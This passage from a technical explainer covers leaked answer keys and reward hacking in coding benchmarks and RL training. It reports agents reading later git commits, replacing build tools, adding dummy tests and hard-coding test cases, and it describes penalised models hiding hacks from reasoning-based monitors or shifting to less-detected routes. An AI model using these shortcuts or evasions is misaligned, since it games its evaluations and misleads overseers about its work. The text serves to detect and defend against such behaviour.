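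Memory also remains in both versions, and OpenAI found that it helped models pass tests that required details missing from the task description. A leak can supply the same details, so an agent that fails without the leak may have written a working fix but not used the function name the tests expect.

This could account for part of the gap on SWE-bench Pro. In Datacurve's audit, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the solutions that the audit's judge marked correct. The judge can be wrong too, so the figure measures disagreement and isn't a confirmed error rate. To measure the effect on the gap, an evaluator could review the submissions that fail only in the closed version and count how many fix the bug.

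## Checking training environments and using detections in training

A leak in a benchmark inflates a model's score without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model by rewarding successful runs, each reward for reading the answer key makes the model more likely to read it again.

### How rewarded reads spread

This happens, for example, in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Some versions also divide this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Training then makes the actions in a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

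Suppose the model attempts the date-parser task eight times. Seven runs fail, and one passes by running `git show` on the later commit. The average reward is 1/8, so the passing run has an advantage of +7/8 and each failed run has −1/8. The update makes `git show` more likely, so more of the next eight runs will use it. Once all eight read the fix and pass, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing more about fixing parsers from the task.

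A model can quickly learn in training to look through a repository's later history. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that trained in containers where that history was still in place. At step 10, about 5% of runs used a git command that reached past the starting commit. By step 200, 99% did. The odds rose from 1:19 to 99:1, doubling about every 17 steps on average. These figures count commands, not use of the fix, but the commands were worth 0.30 in mean reward, so many of the runs probably did use what they read.

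### Checks before and during training

The developer starts by scanning each new environment for answers the agent could read. Which commits to remove depends on where the bug came from. If the project's developers fixed a real bug, the later commits contain the answer. Keeping the older history, as is usual, exposes the answer when the environment's builder inserted the bug, because the earlier commits contain the working code. *SWE-Lego* (2026) therefore removes all history and logs from tasks with inserted bugs and leaves a single snapshot of the code. Before every training, data collection or evaluation run, *Sage-A1.5* (2026) removes the Git objects that expose the solution.

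A scan covers only the places on its list, so the developer next tells an agent to look for shortcuts. An ordinary trial run can easily miss a leak. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing the later git history made no clear difference to several models' scores, but the leak raised scores sharply when the prompt told a model to inspect git history. During training, an agent is likely to find shortcuts that a few trial runs miss, because training repeats the tasks many times and reinforces whatever works. Lu and colleagues found that models may refuse a direct instruction to exploit a benchmark, so asking them to review the environment for weaknesses may work better.

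After closing a leak, the developer repeats both checks, because agents often switch to another route to the answer. The developer also confirms that grading still works. In *Arctic-SWE*, removing the later commits doesn't affect grading, because the developers' fix is stored in the dataset and the starting commit stays checked out.

During training, the developer audits a sample of runs at regular intervals and plots the attempt rate, the access rate and the number of flagged passes. If 5% of runs read the key, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If either rate rises, the developer has reason to pause training and close the route to the key before more runs use it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracks how often a model exploits known flaws in its coding environments and uses text patterns to measure how often it mentions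 doing so. Those flaws let the model fake a pass and don't involve answer keys, but the same two measures would be useful for tracking key reads. If reads rise while mentions fall, a detector based on the model's reasoning is becoming less useful.

### SWE-Marathon's probe and suspicion score

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of these checks in detail. The benchmark has 20 technical tasks, each estimated to take an expert 40 to 400 hours. It is a test rather than a training set, but the same checks would work for either.

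Before accepting a task, the researchers confirm that the reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. They also prompt agents to search for blind spots in the grader instead of solving the task. They patch whatever the agents find and validate the task again. The project's history records 12 exploits that they found and patched this way before release. They repeat this search as agents improve.

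They then ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for 1,300 runs. They used a language model judge to help examine each run's trajectory, submitted files and grader output, and gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The score depends on what the code and commands did, not on what the agent said about them.

| Suspicion score | Meaning | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Honest work, or minor anomalies | 1,121 |
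| 0.3 to 0.85 | The agent probed the grader, read a solution file or drafted a bypass, but didn't submit one | 47 |
| 0.85 or more | The submission contains a deliberate bypass | 132 |

Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. GPT-5.5 submitted one in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Many of these cases were grader gaming, such as replacing a build tool or adding thousands of dummy tests. A case closer to using an answer key involved Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to make a WebAssembly interpreter reject invalid programs. It wrote a function that looked up the invalid examples in the visible test suite and rejected only those. The exploit failed because the grader rebuilt its tests from the specification, so the copied answers no longer matched.

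None of the 132 bypasses earned a reward, which Desai and colleagues credit to their defenses. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because the judge saw the grader's output. The judge may have given some runs high scores partly because they had set off a cheating alarm, and it could have missed bypasses that the grader also missed. The tasks are also so hard that no configuration passed more than 30% of its runs, and some of the 132 would probably have failed without any defenses. Desai and colleagues say they haven't measured how many exploits the audit misses and treat their rates as lower bounds.

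Attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. In training, a working exploit that used so few tokens would be easy for the model to repeat, so it is especially important that the grader not reward it.

### Filtering runs before a model learns from them

Developers also train models by imitation. They collect successful runs, often from a stronger model, and train the new model to reproduce them. Training on a run in which the agent opened the later commit would teach the new model to do the same, so several pipelines filter out such runs.

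*SWE-Lego* reports that its agent sometimes looked at later commits while runs were being collected. It removes the commit history. It also drops passing runs that cheated, for example by changing the tests, and reports that this filtering modestly improved performance. *Sage-A1.5* tests for access by auditing each trajectory for signs that content from the reference solution reached the agent, and uses the verdicts when selecting runs. *One to More, More to One* scans complete trajectories for searches for the target repository, clones, patch downloads and any use of the fix's exact commit number.

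*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) filtered more than a million trajectories down to 600,000, removing about 40%. Its only filter for shortcuts removes runs that edited a file used by the hidden tests. Other filters remove runs that changed no code, exceeded the step limit, or tried to execute code when they weren't allowed to, so the share removed for shortcuts could be far below 40%.

Filtering also changes which tasks the model learns from. In the same pipeline, about 30,000 of 180,000 tasks had no trajectories left after filtering. When answers leak, filtering is most likely to remove the hard tasks that agents passed only by reading the answer.

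### Discarding, withholding reward and penalizing

In reinforcement learning, the developer can discard a flagged run, give it no reward, or penalize it. Suppose a group of eight runs has two honest passes, two flagged passes and four honest failures. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the penalty subtracts 2 from a flagged run's reward. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Treatment | Honest pass | Flagged pass | Honest failure |
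|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Discard | +0.67 | No effect | −0.33 |
| No reward | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Discarding a run in which the agent read a leaked answer keeps that run from being rewarded, but doesn't discourage the agent from reading leaked answers. Keeping the run and withholding the reward discourages this by scoring the run the same as an honest failure. Adding a penalty discourages it more by scoring the run below an honest failure.

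This works as intended only if the detector catches every way of reading the key about equally well. Let d be the chance that the detector flags a read, and λ the amount subtracted from a flagged run. If reading always leads to a pass, its expected reward is

1 − λd.

Setting λ = 1 withholds the reward. Suppose honest work succeeds 10% of the time, and the detector catches 95% of reads with `git show` but only 20% of those in which the agent loads an installed copy of the fixed library in Python.

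| What the agent does | Chance of a flag | Expected reward, no reward if flagged | Expected reward, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs `git show` | 95% | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Loads the fixed copy in Python | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Works honestly | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under either treatment, the Python route earns the most reward. Training would steer the agent away from `git show` and toward the installed copy, so it would be flagged less often while still reading the answers. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that a detector exists, because the runs the detector misses keep their reward. Discarding flagged runs has a milder form of the same problem, since missed reads still keep their full reward.

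A larger penalty discourages reading the leaked answer, but if the detector raises false alarms, too large a penalty also discourages honest work. If honest work succeeds with probability p, reading has a higher expected reward only when the detection rate d is below (1 − p)/λ, where λ is the penalty. In this example, that threshold is 45% for a penalty of 2 and 9% for a penalty of 10. But if the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, a penalty of 10 lowers the expected reward for honest work from 0.10 to −0.10. An agent that gives up immediately and is never flagged earns 0, so training would favor giving up.

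In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. When breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than following it, even after penalties, training can lead a model to treat the rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what the developer wants. More training can then make the model better at evading the monitor. Baum thinks better monitors help but don't solve the underlying problem. The paper analyzes incentives, so it doesn't show how often evasion occurs in practice. With leaked answer keys, the developer can often close the leak, so the model can no longer earn reward by reading the key that way, even if a detector would have missed it.

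### Google's accidental penalty

A penalty can also change what a model writes about its actions without changing the actions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The frequency of hacking-related terms, used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, fell by 61% during training, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

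If the 26% increase means that 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, then unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. A detector that relied on the model's reasoning would have shown a 10% drop in hacking, and a simple count of suspicious words would have shown a 61% drop, even though hacking rose by 26%.

In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But once training has penalized a model's reasoning, fewer mentions of cheating are poor evidence that the model cheats less.

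It is harder for an agent to hide reading an answer key this way, because the evidence is in tool outputs that the model doesn't write. If training penalizes flagged reads, the greater risk is that the agent shifts to methods that never print the key, such as a script that compares its results with a hidden test.

### HackTrace

Another approach examines the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as it produces each token. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognize shortcuts from these states while the model writes code. One version scores every token and averages the eight highest scores, so a short suspicious passage can stand out in a long answer.

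The researchers collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve short programming problems in up to three turns. The model could rewrite its solution and, in some runs, the visible tests. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the runs. The rest had failed without changing the tests, so a rule marked them as honest. A run counted as a shortcut if its final files showed altered tests, hard-coded outputs, special cases for the visible inputs or another way around the evaluation.

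These labels don't cover reads of an answer key, because they describe the agent's final files rather than its actions. The agent also had no command line it could use to search for a hidden solution. If an agent copied the developers' three-line fix into the date parser, this scheme would label the result honest, because the final file would contain a correct, general solution. A similar detector for reads would need labeled examples, which planted decoys could provide.

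HackTrace is very accurate on the shortcuts it covers. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that the detector scores a run with a shortcut higher than an honest run on the same problem. AUC was 0.987 using internal states alone, 0.985 using simple features of the final files, and 0.997 using both. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, the combined version catches 99% of shortcuts. About 20% of the test runs contained a shortcut, so roughly 96% of its flags would be correct. If only 1% of runs contained a shortcut, half the flags would be false.

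The prompts had told the model to pass "by any means necessary." When the researchers removed that wording from the version with read-only tests, only 37 of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut. Without retraining, the detectors based on internal states caught 73% to 86% of those 37 runs and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of honest runs.

Including failed shortcuts in the training labels also mattered. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful exploits had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks honest runs as more suspicious than attempts. A detector for answer-key reads should therefore probably learn from failed runs as well as passes.

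Jiang and colleagues then used the detector's score, from 0 to 1, as a penalty in GRPO. They multiplied the score by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. The table shows one set of 120-step training runs.

| Penalty weight | Share of passes that cheated | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

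With a weight of 0.5, a shortcut that passes still earns at least 0.5 even if the detector is certain, more than the 0 for an honest failure. At a weight of 10, cheating nearly disappeared, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed. Jiang and colleagues trained for at most 360 steps and didn't test attacks designed to fool the detector.

A detector based on word frequencies did much worse when used as a penalty in training. By step 240, its AUC on the model's own passing runs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and cheating was back to 46% of passes. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its shortcuts, and the detector missed 339 of the 344 shortcuts. A HackTrace detector not used in that training still flagged 96% of them. Developers who train against one detector can therefore check whether a drop in flags reflects less cheating by using a different kind of detector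 that is kept out of the reward.
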